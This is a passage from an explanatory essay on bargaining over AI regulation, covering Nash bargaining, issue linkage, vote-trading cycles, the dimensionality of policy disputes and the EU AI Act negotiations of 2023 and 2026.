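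John Nash derived the solution in 1950 from conditions he thought a reasonable agreement should meet. No other agreement should be better for both parties, and parties in identical positions should get the same. The agreement should not change if a party measures its gains in different units, or if the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway. For two parties, only the product rule meets all these conditions.

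The Nash solution can differ from an exact swap. If the developer would lose only 15 from failure, it would refuse the even split, under which it loses 20. The Nash solution would then keep disclosure at 0 but reduce depth to about 9.2. The developer would lose 9.2 and the regulator 12.5, so the party with less need for a deal would again do better.

### Linking issues

The parties can make the trade only if they negotiate the two issues together. Suppose they hold separate talks instead, and each party's loss from failure divides in proportion to how much it cares about each issue, with 22.5 on its more important issue and 7.5 on the other. The Nash solution for each issue is then 5. The regulator cares three times as much about depth, but this gives it no advantage in the talks on depth because it also loses three times as much if they fail. The parties end up with the even split and lose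 20 each, twice as much as in the trade.

Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. The benefit resembles that of trade in goods, in which countries export what they can produce at a lower relative cost. A party concedes on issues that matter relatively little to it in return for concessions on issues that matter relatively more.

Linkage can also be a form of pressure. In the early 1970s, the United States got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observe that most well-known linkage proposals seem to have been attempts by a government strong on one issue to use that strength on others. Their own theory is about linkages that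 leave both sides better off. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart from outside, since in both a government refuses to settle one issue until it is satisfied on another.

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treats the lists of issues and parties as choices the negotiators make, and argues that these choices can decide the outcome. Adding an issue can create a deal where there was none. Suppose that if talks fail, the regulator loses 12 on depth and 4 on disclosure, while the developer loses 4 on depth and 12 on disclosure. On depth alone, the regulator would accept nothing below 6 and the developer nothing above 4. On disclosure alone, their limits are also 6 and 4, so separate talks fail on both issues. But when the issues are negotiated together, each party loses 16 if talks fail and only 10 under the trade.

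Adding an issue can also destroy a deal. In the original version of the example, the trade leaves the developer 20 better off than it would be without an agreement. If the regulator then insists on a liability rule that would lower the developer's payoff by 25, the developer rejects the whole package. The regulator would have to drop the rule or offer something else.

Larger packages also take more work to negotiate. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that early writers on linkage emphasised its higher transaction costs. Someone who understands compute thresholds may not know much about trade secrets, so a combined negotiation needs more experts and more time. A dispute on one issue can also hold up agreement on all the others.

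When parties may sign separate agreements with different partners, they can avoid linkage by joining only the agreements they like. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) models a rule against this, called a tie-in, which requires every agreement to cover several issues. The EU's code of practice has no such rule, so xAI, the developer of the Grok models, could sign the chapter on safety and security alone. With a tie-in, xAI would have had to choose between the whole code and none of it, so it might have accepted the other chapters or rejected the safety and security chapter too.

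### Settling issues together or in sequence

Even when parties agree to a trade in principle, it may fail if they settle its parts one at a time and each part is final once settled. For example, the developer could accept a depth of 10 in the hope of getting no disclosure in return. Once depth is settled, the regulator already has its side of the trade and could press for an even split on disclosure. The developer would then lose 10 on depth and 15 on disclosure, which is worse than an even split on both issues. If the developer expects this, it will not make the first concession.

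Negotiators often protect themselves with the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. In the example, the regulator would still need the developer's consent to get a depth of 10, and would still lose 30 if the talks failed. If the parties provisionally set depth at 10, the Nash solution for the remaining issue puts disclosure at 0, which completes the trade. But under this rule a single unresolved issue can hold up everything else.

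The economist Chaim Fershtman showed in 1990 that when two parties bargain over issues in sequence, the order can change how much each of them gets. So they may disagree about the agenda before they discuss any rules. Younghwan In and Roberto Serrano later studied talks in which each offer covers only one issue, chosen by the party making it. They found that such talks can have many outcomes, some with wasteful delays, even if the parties know each other's preferences. Letting the parties make offers on several issues at once reduces this problem, because they can propose both sides of a trade together.

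These models have only two parties, and no third party votes on the result. EU negotiations have dozens of participants, and most would want to know about any deal between two others.

### The Exchange Model

Frans Stokman and Reinier van Oosten built a model in 1994 to predict trades in larger groups. It uses the same information as the compromise model. Arregui and colleagues describe how it works:

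1. The model first predicts each outcome without any trades, using the weighted mean of the parties' positions.
2. It then looks for pairs of parties that are on opposite sides of the predicted outcome on two issues and differ in which of the two they care about more.
3. Each party in a pair moves towards the other on the issue it cares about relatively less. One of them moves all the way to the other's position, and the other moves just far enough to make their gains equal.
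4. The trades with the largest gains happen first. The model deletes any that these have made impossible.
5. A new round then starts from revised positions, and the process continues for ten rounds.

Agreements bind parties only within a round. A party carries only part of its shift into the next round, and the more it cares about the issue, the smaller that part is. If a party with a salience of 50 out of 100 agreed to move its position from 100 to 50, it would start the next round at 75.

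In the running example, the model yields no trades. The predicted outcome with equal weights is (5,4). A and B are on the same side of it on depth, and C already has the coverage it wants. Changing only how much A and B cared about each issue would not help them trade with each other, because the obstacle is the pattern of positions.

The regulator and the developer can make a trade that leaves a third party worse off. Suppose a company that builds products on the developer's models wants full disclosure, so that it gets information about the models, and no evaluations, so that it doesn't have to wait for them. It loses 2 per point on each issue. All three parties have equal influence, and each party's salience on an issue is its loss per point.

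| | Depth | Disclosure | Regulator's loss | Developer's loss | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| After the trade | 6.67 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 16.67 | 26.67 |

The developer now supports a depth of 10 and the regulator supports a disclosure level of 0. The company keeps its position, so the outcome moves only part of the way. The regulator and the developer each gain 3.33 points, and the company loses 6.67, as much as the other two gain together.

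Arregui and colleagues illustrate the model with the EU's tobacco directive of 2001. Two of the disputed issues were whether to ban words such as "light" and "mild" from packets and whether to draw up a list of ingredients. France at first wanted a complete ban on such words, at 100 on the scale. The model predicted that France would move to 80 in a trade with Portugal over the ingredients, and it did. But the model also predicted that Portugal would move only from 25 to 30 on the ban, and Portugal moved to 80. A correct forecast of one country's final position is therefore weak evidence that the trade took place.

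The starting positions may also be unreliable. In Arregui, Stokman and Thomson's *Compromise, exchange and challenge in the European Union* (2006), one informant explains that positions tend to be more extreme at the start and converge as negotiators learn what is politically feasible. If governments exaggerate their opening demands so that they have something to give up, a model that uses those demands as their true positions will include concessions in which they give up nothing they wanted. Across the EU data, the exchange model predicted changes in position about as well as the compromise model, which has no trades.

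König and Proksch (2006), in *Exchanging and voting in the Council*, use a different model of exchange, based on the work of the sociologist James Coleman. Governments trade influence as if in a market, giving up some control over issues they care less about to gain more over issues they care more about. They trade if this gets them a better result than the Commission's best proposal that could win the required votes. König and Proksch applied the model to the EU's honey directive of 2001, which dealt with the Commission's powers to update the rules and with labels showing where honey came from. In their calculations, Germany could give up influence over the labels in exchange for more influence over the Commission's powers.

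Thirteen of the fifteen governments preferred the predicted exchange to the result without it. But the exchange prediction was hardly more accurate, missing the actual outcome by 45.6 points, compared with 46.4 for the prediction without an exchange. The clearest concession was on a third issue that the model left out. The United Kingdom wanted to keep the label "baker's honey" for a type that the stricter proposal would have marked as intended for industrial use. Most governments that opposed this cared little about it, and the final directive allowed the exception. The United Kingdom abstained anyway, as did Belgium, and Spain voted against.

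### Losses to other parties and the return of cycles

The main objection to settling disputes through trades is that the people who make them do not bear all of the losses. In the three-party example, the trade between the regulator and the developer took as much from the company as it gave to them. A veto would give the company only limited protection. If the company would also lose 30 from failure, it would accept a loss of 26.67, even though it was better off before the other two made their deal. Parties outside the negotiation have no veto.

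When a majority can decide, trades also bring back the instability that vetoes removed. Suppose three legislators vote on a low compute threshold and on deep evaluations. The table shows how much each gains or loses from every combination, compared with passing neither.

| Package | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold only | 3 | −1 | −3 |
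| Evaluations only | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Both rules | 2 | 2 | −6 |

In separate votes, each rule fails by two votes to one. Legislators 1 and 2 can each gain 2 by supporting each other's rule, so that both pass. But legislators 1 and 3 prefer the threshold alone to both rules, and legislators 2 and 3 prefer neither rule to the threshold alone. Majority voting therefore cycles from neither rule to both rules, then to the threshold alone, and back to neither.

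Peter Bernholz and Thomas Schwartz showed in the 1970s that this connection holds whenever preferences are separable and a majority prefers the result of the trade to the result of separate votes. Any package that differs from the result of the separate votes settles at least one issue against the wishes of the majority on that issue, so a majority prefers the same package with only that issue changed. The only possible majority winner is therefore the result of the separate votes, but a majority prefers the result of the trade to it, so there is no majority winner.

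With three legislators, any two who trade are a majority. In a larger legislature, two members may swap decisive votes even though most of their colleagues dislike the combined result. A majority winner can exist in that case, and the members who lose from the swap have a reason to make their own trade to restore it. The theorem does not apply if preferences are not separable. For example, a majority might want deep evaluations only if the threshold also passes, and could then support the two rules together without any cycle.

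This makes it harder to argue, as Gordon Tullock did, that vote trading explains why legislatures are stable. A trade can hold if its parts are in one bill that nobody may divide, or if members expect to need each other's votes again. In those cases, the stability comes from procedure or from the members' continuing relationships. Evidence that legislators exchanged concessions on AI rules would not show that the resulting law was safe from being overturned by another majority, and might even suggest that it was vulnerable.

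If all three legislators had a veto, legislator 3 would block the trade. The other two gain 4 between them, so they could not make up for legislator 3's loss of 6 even if they could compensate it in the same units. Unanimity blocks trades like this one, but it also lets legislator 3 block a trade that would bring large benefits to everyone else and only a small loss to itself, unless the others find a way to compensate it.

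### A simulation of bargaining over fairness rules

Some researchers have begun to test negotiation procedures on AI rules, using software agents in place of governments or companies. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) proposes that the parties affected by an AI system should negotiate a contract about its fairness. The contract has a fairness threshold that limits disparities between groups, a harm weight that determines how heavily harm counts, and an accuracy budget that limits how much accuracy the system may lose to achieve fairness. System designers almost always set such parameters on their own.

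The simulation in *Bargaining Over Bias* had 20 stakeholders and ran for 150 rounds under four negotiation protocols. One was a hybrid that uses medians to set the scope of the negotiation and then applies Nash bargaining. It reached agreement in every round and scored 4.06 for total satisfaction, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. Unanimity never produced an agreement. The paper also recommends the hybrid because outsiders can audit its median step.

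The result suggests that narrowing the options before trading can help a large group. It is less informative about unanimity in general. Even if some contract would have been acceptable to all 20 stakeholders, they could have failed to find it, and whether such a contract exists depends on what each would get without one. Real parties might also concede more as the consequences of having no agreement get worse for them, or pretend that those consequences are minor.

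The comparison with Nash bargaining depends on the measure of success. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is zero if any party gains nothing, so it protects parties that would otherwise do badly. Total satisfaction can rise when many stakeholders gain a little and a few lose a lot. The hybrid's higher score therefore does not show that every stakeholder preferred its results.

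An agreement can also satisfy the negotiators without being fair to the people the system affects, as *Bargaining Over Bias* makes clear. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) similarly notes that an outcome can meet a statistical test of equal treatment between groups and still leave one party worse off than if it had refused to take part. Conversely, all 20 stakeholders could sign a contract under which a lending system keeps rejecting applicants who had no part in the talks.

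## How many separate issues AI regulation contains

A law with three parts may still involve only one dispute. If every government that wants a lower compute threshold also wants deeper evaluations and wider disclosure, in the same proportion, the governments' positions lie on one line and the median government's package wins. Political scientists call the number of independent scales needed to describe the parties' positions the number of dimensions, and they estimate it from votes, surveys and texts.

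### Counting dimensions from votes

Researchers usually estimate the number of separate issues from the roll-call record, which lists how each legislator voted on each question. A statistical procedure places the legislators on a line so that, on as many votes as possible, a dividing point separates the yes votes from the no votes. Researchers then repeat this in two dimensions, with a dividing line instead of a point, and see how much better the votes fit.

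The cycle in the running example shows how a second dimension appears in a voting record. Each of the three parties is alone in opposing one of the three changes. If the parties are placed on a line, a dividing point can separate the party at either end from the other two, but it can't isolate the party in the middle. Whatever order the parties are in, the vote in which the middle party is alone does not fit on the line.

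Real voting records always contain some votes that do not fit, so researchers measure how many. The common measure is the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE). It compares the model's mistakes with those of someone who guesses that every legislator votes with the majority:

$$\text{APRE} = \frac{\sum_j (m_j - e_j)}{\sum_j m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of legislators on the losing side of vote $j$ and $e_j$ is the number the model gets wrong. If 40 legislators lose a vote and the model misplaces 10, the score for that vote is 0.75. A perfect model scores 1.

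In the US Senate from 1945 to 2010, one or two dimensions explain most votes, and in recent Senates the second adds nothing to the fit. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, argue that this is weak evidence that senators disagree about only one thing. The most widely used procedure for estimating these dimensions has no formal test for how many there are, so researchers have to judge when the fit is good enough. When the two parties are far apart, votes on many separate issues can also look as if they fall along a single dimension.

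Suppose a legislature has two parties of 50 members and holds 100 votes, all of them ties. On 90 votes, the parties oppose each other as blocs. The other ten are about evaluation depth, and half of each party wants deeper tests. A line that only separates the parties predicts the 90 votes perfectly and does no better than guessing on the ten. Its APRE is 0.90, which looks like strong support for one dimension, even though evaluation depth divides the members in a way unrelated to party.

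Aldrich and colleagues ran 3,600 simulations of a 101-member legislature with two parties and between one and 20 real issues. When the parties did not differ, the results resembled the Senate's only if there were one to three real issues. When the parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, the procedure found one or two dimensions even if there were really fifteen. The simulated members voted on their own preferences, without pressure from leaders. Party discipline can add to the effect. Aldrich and colleagues cite research on the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties and whose votes did not reduce to one dimension.

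Their remedy is to analyse each party separately. In the example, the ten votes on evaluation depth would then stand out, because they are the only ones that divide members of the same party. When Aldrich and colleagues analysed the Senate this way, the evidence for a small number of dimensions became relatively weak. Analysing one bill at a time has a similar effect. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that several dimensions are the norm for most major bills in both chambers of Congress. A negotiation over an AI law is much closer to a single bill than to a whole Congress.

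How a researcher combines the votes also matters, because separate totals for two bills don't show how many senators voted for one and against the other. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) looks at two Senate bills from the Congress that began in 2013. Twenty-nine Democrats voted for both and 23 Republicans voted against both, but 44 senators did something else. If senators' positions fall along a single line, they can split their votes in only one way, either yes on the first bill and no on the second or the reverse. If many senators split each way, one dimension would not be enough.

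Predicting hidden data is a better test than goodness of fit. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) applied this test to 212.9 million ratings from Community Notes, where users of X rate corrections to misleading posts. A second dimension, which the paper interprets as trust in institutions, improved the predictions, and a third added little. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the gains diminished after two dimensions for the US Congress of 2023 and 2024.

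Placing the parties in a multi-party legislature on a single line can produce meaningless results. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) reports that two standard methods disagree about where some parties in South Korea's National Assembly stand. More generally, *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that the choice of data and assumptions can greatly change estimated positions.

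All of these studies cover legislation or disagreement in general, so none gives a number for AI rules. Voting records on AI would also omit bills that never reach the floor. *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (2025) describes how this distorted the record on civil rights in the US House of Representatives, where a committee dominated by southern Democrats blocked most of the bills. The political scientist Eric Schickler had to use petitions, speeches and bill sponsorships in addition to votes.

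### Officials, lobbyists and the public

Researchers can use a survey to identify dimensions if they ask the same people about several issues and examine which answers go together. Most surveys on AI regulation report only the level of support for each measure.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, and it rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent. Support varied by policy, as 72 percent thought regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, but only 52 percent thought so of auditing hiring systems for bias.

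Given those two figures, anywhere from 24 to 52 percent of officials could support both policies. If a single scale explained the answers, everyone who favoured the less popular policy would also favour the more popular one, and the overlap would be 52 percent. A smaller overlap would mean that some officials wanted audits without the broader regulation, while others wanted the reverse. The main results do not include the overlap, so they do not show whether the several issues in the survey are separate.

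Democrats supported a broad range of the policies more than Republicans did. That fits a single partisan scale, but it is also the pattern Aldrich and colleagues warn about. These officials serve counties, towns and cities, and 57 percent of them thought they were unlikely to make any decisions on AI in the next few years.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, studied 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The submissions came from companies, business associations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), research institutions and others. Each respondent rated the importance of six mandatory requirements from 1 to 5: good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. Tallberg and colleagues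 averaged the six ratings to get a score for regulatory stringency.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. But Tallberg and colleagues assumed that the main conflict was between innovation and protection, and averaging the answers puts every respondent on that one scale. A company that rates record-keeping 5 and human oversight 3 gets the same average on those two questions as one that rates them 3 and 5. The overall mean was 4.5 out of 5, which also left little room for respondents to differ. None of the six questions was about a compute threshold.

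These respondents were lobbying the negotiators, and who responds depends on how a government asks. Individuals made up 36 percent of the respondents when Australia's government invited comments on AI, and firms made up 23.7 percent, but the mix varied significantly across the three countries that *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares. Public comments in the United States are another possible source. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 of them on 40 potential regulations for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), but they extracted the evidence that commenters cited, so someone would still have to code what each commenter wanted on each issue.

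Polls often ask the public about one trade-off at a time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. A single question like this cannot distinguish people's views on the separate issues in AI regulation.

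Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment that can separate the issues better. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly and independently in their goal (innovation or safety), their mode (government authority or self-regulation by companies) and their level (national or international), which let the researchers measure how each feature affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal with a safety goal than one with an innovation goal. The gaps for mode and level were about a quarter as large.

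The national averages do not fit on one line, as three of the countries show:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Strong preference | Government | International |
| Brazil | Weaker preference | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Not statistically significant | Government | National |

Brazil differs from Germany and China on mode, so it must be at one end of any line through the three countries. China differs from the other two on level, so it must be at the other end, with Germany in between. But Germany has the strongest preference for safety, which would put it at an end, so no single line fits the countries' positions on all three issues.

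Differences between respondents also suggest more than one underlying attitude. People who saw AI as risky cared more about safety, while people who favoured international cooperation in general cared more about the level of regulation. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about safety but more about government authority. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of the three preferences.

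This is the best evidence here that views on AI regulation have several dimensions, but it has two limits. It measures public opinion, and a government's negotiators may follow an industry ministry more closely than they follow the average citizen. It also concerns the general design of regulation, so views on thresholds, evaluations and disclosure could still be correlated with one another, even if all three were unrelated to views on whether rules should be national or international.

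Policy texts are a third source of evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policy documents on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The tool can show that two bills have different priorities, but it cannot count the dimensions of a dispute, because Carvão and colleagues chose the attributes in advance and because a bill's text shows the final compromise more clearly than what each party wanted.

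### Whether "stricter" has one meaning

Even if the same parties asked for stricter rules on every issue, they might not agree on which rules are stricter. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a paper on the risks of synthetic voices, reviews several AI bills in Congress. All require some disclosure, but they differ in who must receive the information and what it must cover. One law might require developers to publish a short summary, and another to give regulators a long confidential report. An advocacy group and a regulator could reasonably disagree about which is stricter.

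The effect of a rule can also run against its wording. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a model in which a tougher requirement makes the final product less safe. It has a regulator and two companies: a generalist that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces two minimum levels of safety, one for the generalist's model and one for the specialist's finished product. Either can be zero.
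2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the model to safety level $s_0$.
4. The specialist pays to raise it to a final level $s_1$, or withdraws, in which case neither company earns anything.

Safer products bring in more revenue, and each additional bit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, with an even split, the companies' profits are

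$$U_G = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - s_0^2, \qquad U_D = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - (s_1 - s_0)^2,$$

where $G$ is the generalist and $D$ the specialist. Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. That happens after each has added 0.25, so the final level is 0.50.

The generalist has no reason to contribute less. If it contributed nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist would save 0.0625 in costs but lose 0.125 in revenue.

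Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. If the generalist does nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49 itself. It can just afford to, so it stays in the market. The generalist still saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue, so it stops investing in safety. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no rule. In Laufer and colleagues' version, the companies also renegotiate the split, and the result is again 0.49.

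The table applies the same formulas to other requirements, keeping the even split.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
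| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum below 0.375 for the specialist changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one above 0.50 raises it. A party that cares only about the safety of the final product would therefore rank a minimum of 0.60 first, 0.30 second and 0.40 last. Those preferences have two peaks, so majority voting could cycle even if the specialist's minimum were the only issue.

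The two minimums also interact. If the generalist had to reach 0.25, the level it chooses when there are no rules, a minimum of 0.40 for the specialist would do no harm. A party's best rule for specialists therefore depends on what the law requires of generalists, so its preferences are not separable. Laufer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses training computation to help distinguish the two kinds of company. A dispute over a compute threshold can therefore be partly about who has to do the work, and not only about how many models the law covers.

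The last two rows of the table have the same final safety, but the generalist earns much more when only the specialist faces a rule. Two parties could therefore agree on how safe AI products should be and still disagree about which company should have to meet the rule. Both companies do better under the rule in the last row than with no regulation. They could not reach that result by a private promise, because the specialist would gain by cutting its contribution once the generalist had paid for its own. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation.

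They prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum for the specialist lowers safety. They also find this effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety. But the model contains no data on actual companies, and it assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce it. The model also assumes that a specialist can add any safety the generalist leaves out, which may be unrealistic for a dangerous ability that the generalist's AI model already has. The model shows that "strict" can be ambiguous, but not how often this matters in practice.

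### Data on the negotiators

To count the dimensions in a particular negotiation, researchers would need to know each negotiator's position on every issue and how much they cared about it. The EU data set used for forecasting has this information for laws on other subjects. For an AI law, interviewers could set up separate scales for the threshold, the depth of evaluations, disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the public, then ask participants to place each government, legislative group and developer with a say in the outcome on each scale. The interviews would need to take place before the final text was settled, because positions converge during bargaining and participants may later describe the result as what they had always wanted.

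Salience matters as much as position. If no party cared about disclosure, their different positions on it would add a dimension to the data but not to the bargaining. Three parties' positions always fit in two dimensions, however many issues they discuss, so only a negotiation with many participants can really test how many dimensions there are. With enough participants, researchers could hide some positions and check whether two dimensions predicted the hidden ones better than one did. They could then repeat the test within each party or bloc, as Aldrich and colleagues recommend.

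If AI regulation turned out to have two dimensions, a cycle would be possible but not certain. Even A, B and C would have a stable package if each had a veto or if a fourth party at (5,4) joined them.

To demonstrate a cycle, researchers would have to work out which packages could have defeated one another under the actual decision rule. They could estimate this from each party's position on each issue and how much the issue matters to it. They would need the drafts and voting records to find out whether the parties proposed those packages, and whether anyone tried to replace the one they adopted.

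## What settled the European Union's packages of 2023 and 2026

The European Union has negotiated two packages of AI rules: the AI Act, agreed in 2023, and a set of amendments to it in 2026, often called the AI omnibus. Leaked notes, official documents and press reports record many of the offers and refusals in both negotiations. These sources are enough to test parts of the four accounts, though they do not give every government's position on every issue.

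### How an EU law passes

The European Commission proposes a law, and two bodies must approve the same text: the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote. Their negotiators usually work out that text in trilogues, which are closed meetings that the Commission also attends. In the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, every legislative agreement came at first reading or early in the second, according to Egendal (2025), in *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*. In a first-reading agreement, the Council accepts Parliament's text without amendments. The negotiators therefore make their deal before the final votes, and Parliament and the Council then accept or reject the whole package.

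Each team works from a mandate. Parliament votes on its opening position, and the governments' ambassadors to the EU set the Council's. The country that holds the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, negotiates for the governments. Officials go through the law in a table with four columns, for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked note from the second negotiation, marks provisionally agreed rows in green. Officials settle most points this way, and politicians bargain over the rest as a package.

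In Parliament, a law needs a majority of the votes cast. In the Council, it needs a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of governments (15 of the 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Thirteen governments can block a law whatever their populations. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members that together represent more than 35 percent of the population.

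This is well short of Greenberg's bound, which for two issues requires more than two thirds of the votes, or 19 governments. The population condition does not make up the difference. A winning coalition can leave out up to 12 governments and 35 percent of the population. Three coalitions can therefore leave out up to 36 governments and 105 percent of the population between them, which is more than the whole EU, so they may have no member in common. With current populations, one coalition could lack Germany, Spain and the seven smallest states, another France, Italy, Croatia, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Slovakia, and the third the other eleven. If the Council decided alone, it could cycle over two issues.

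Parliament's veto guarantees a core if Parliament behaves as a single actor. But Parliament has 720 members, and its majority can shift. As in the earlier example of a second chamber, requiring its consent adds stability only to the extent that its members want something different from what the governments want.

The Commission has some control over the agenda. Parliament and the Council can normally act only on its proposals, and the Council needs unanimity to accept an amendment that the Commission opposes.

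### The AI Act talks of 2023

By November 2023, the most difficult issue was foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other companies adapt to many tasks. Parliament and Spain, which held the presidency, wanted a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. According to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), these rules would include adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead. Bareis, who argues for strict regulation, attributes their position to pressure from two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

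On 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked to drop the tiered approach, and Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting. IAPP (2023), an association for privacy specialists, reports that the Spanish presidency then mediated. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP that when the meeting broke up he would have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance. Five days later he put the chance of finishing it before the 2024 elections at 50 percent.

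The three governments could not block the Act by themselves. They represented about 47 percent of the EU's population, far more than the 35 percent they needed, but blocking also required a fourth government. The presidency could hardly rule out that one of the other 24 would join them.

Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's negotiators with Brando Benifei, described three "interlinked" clusters of unresolved questions. They concerned foundation models, police use of remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), and the division of enforcement between national and EU authorities. He said the negotiators had to solve them in parallel and his team was preparing scenarios for each.

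Both sides treated 6 December as the last realistic date. IAPP expected that missing it would mean a delay of at least a year, because of the European elections in June 2024. The talks would then restart with a new Parliament, new Commissioners and Hungary holding the presidency.

The first session began on the afternoon of 6 December, ran for 22 hours and produced a provisional agreement on foundation models. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* describes the agreement as close to a compromise that the Commission had proposed between the tiered approach and the wishes of France, Germany and Italy. Every model would have to meet some requirements, and higher-risk models would have to meet more. Codes of conduct stayed in the text as a supplement to the rules.

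Police powers were still unresolved. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position. They returned on the morning of 8 December and reached a deal shortly before midnight. Reporting on the final agreement, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on foundation models and that the Council had the advantage on security.

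The table summarises the main disputes. The salience column is inferred from what negotiators said and did, since nobody measured how much each side cared.

| Issue | Parliament's opening position | Governments' opening position | Apparent salience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Binding rules, stricter for high-impact models | Spanish presidency: tiered rules. France, Germany and Italy: codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | High for Parliament and for the three governments | Binding rules, stricter above a compute threshold, with codes to support them |
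| Real-time biometric identification by police | A ban, with narrow exceptions at most | Wider exceptions | High on both sides | Allowed for listed purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Other prohibited practices | A long list | Willing to concede, except on security | High for governments only where security was involved | Bans on several practices, with exemptions that some governments requested |
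| Military and defence uses | Not clear from press reports | A broad exemption, including for contractors | High for France, which led the request | Exempt, including contractors |
| Enforcement | A strong role at EU level | Not clear from press reports | Lower; Tudorache called it "less heated" | An AI Office within the Commission |

### How the compute threshold entered the Act

Parliament's original definition of a foundation model, which Bareis quotes, includes no computation threshold. The tiered approach required one, or some other test, to separate high-impact models from the rest.

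IAPP reports that during the December 2023 talks, Reuters saw a document under which the Commission would keep a list of models that posed a systemic risk. According to Agence Europe, the final deal set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

Neither report names who proposed the figure or mentions a rival one, so there is no evidence that governments bargained over the threshold as A, B and C do over coverage. The open dispute was about whether binding rules should exist at all. The exact number mattered a great deal to developers near the threshold, but it may have mattered less to the negotiators once they had settled that dispute, especially as the Commission can change it.

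### The 2026 amendments

The AI Act imposes its heaviest general duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and Parliament and the Council soon agreed on December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems in products.

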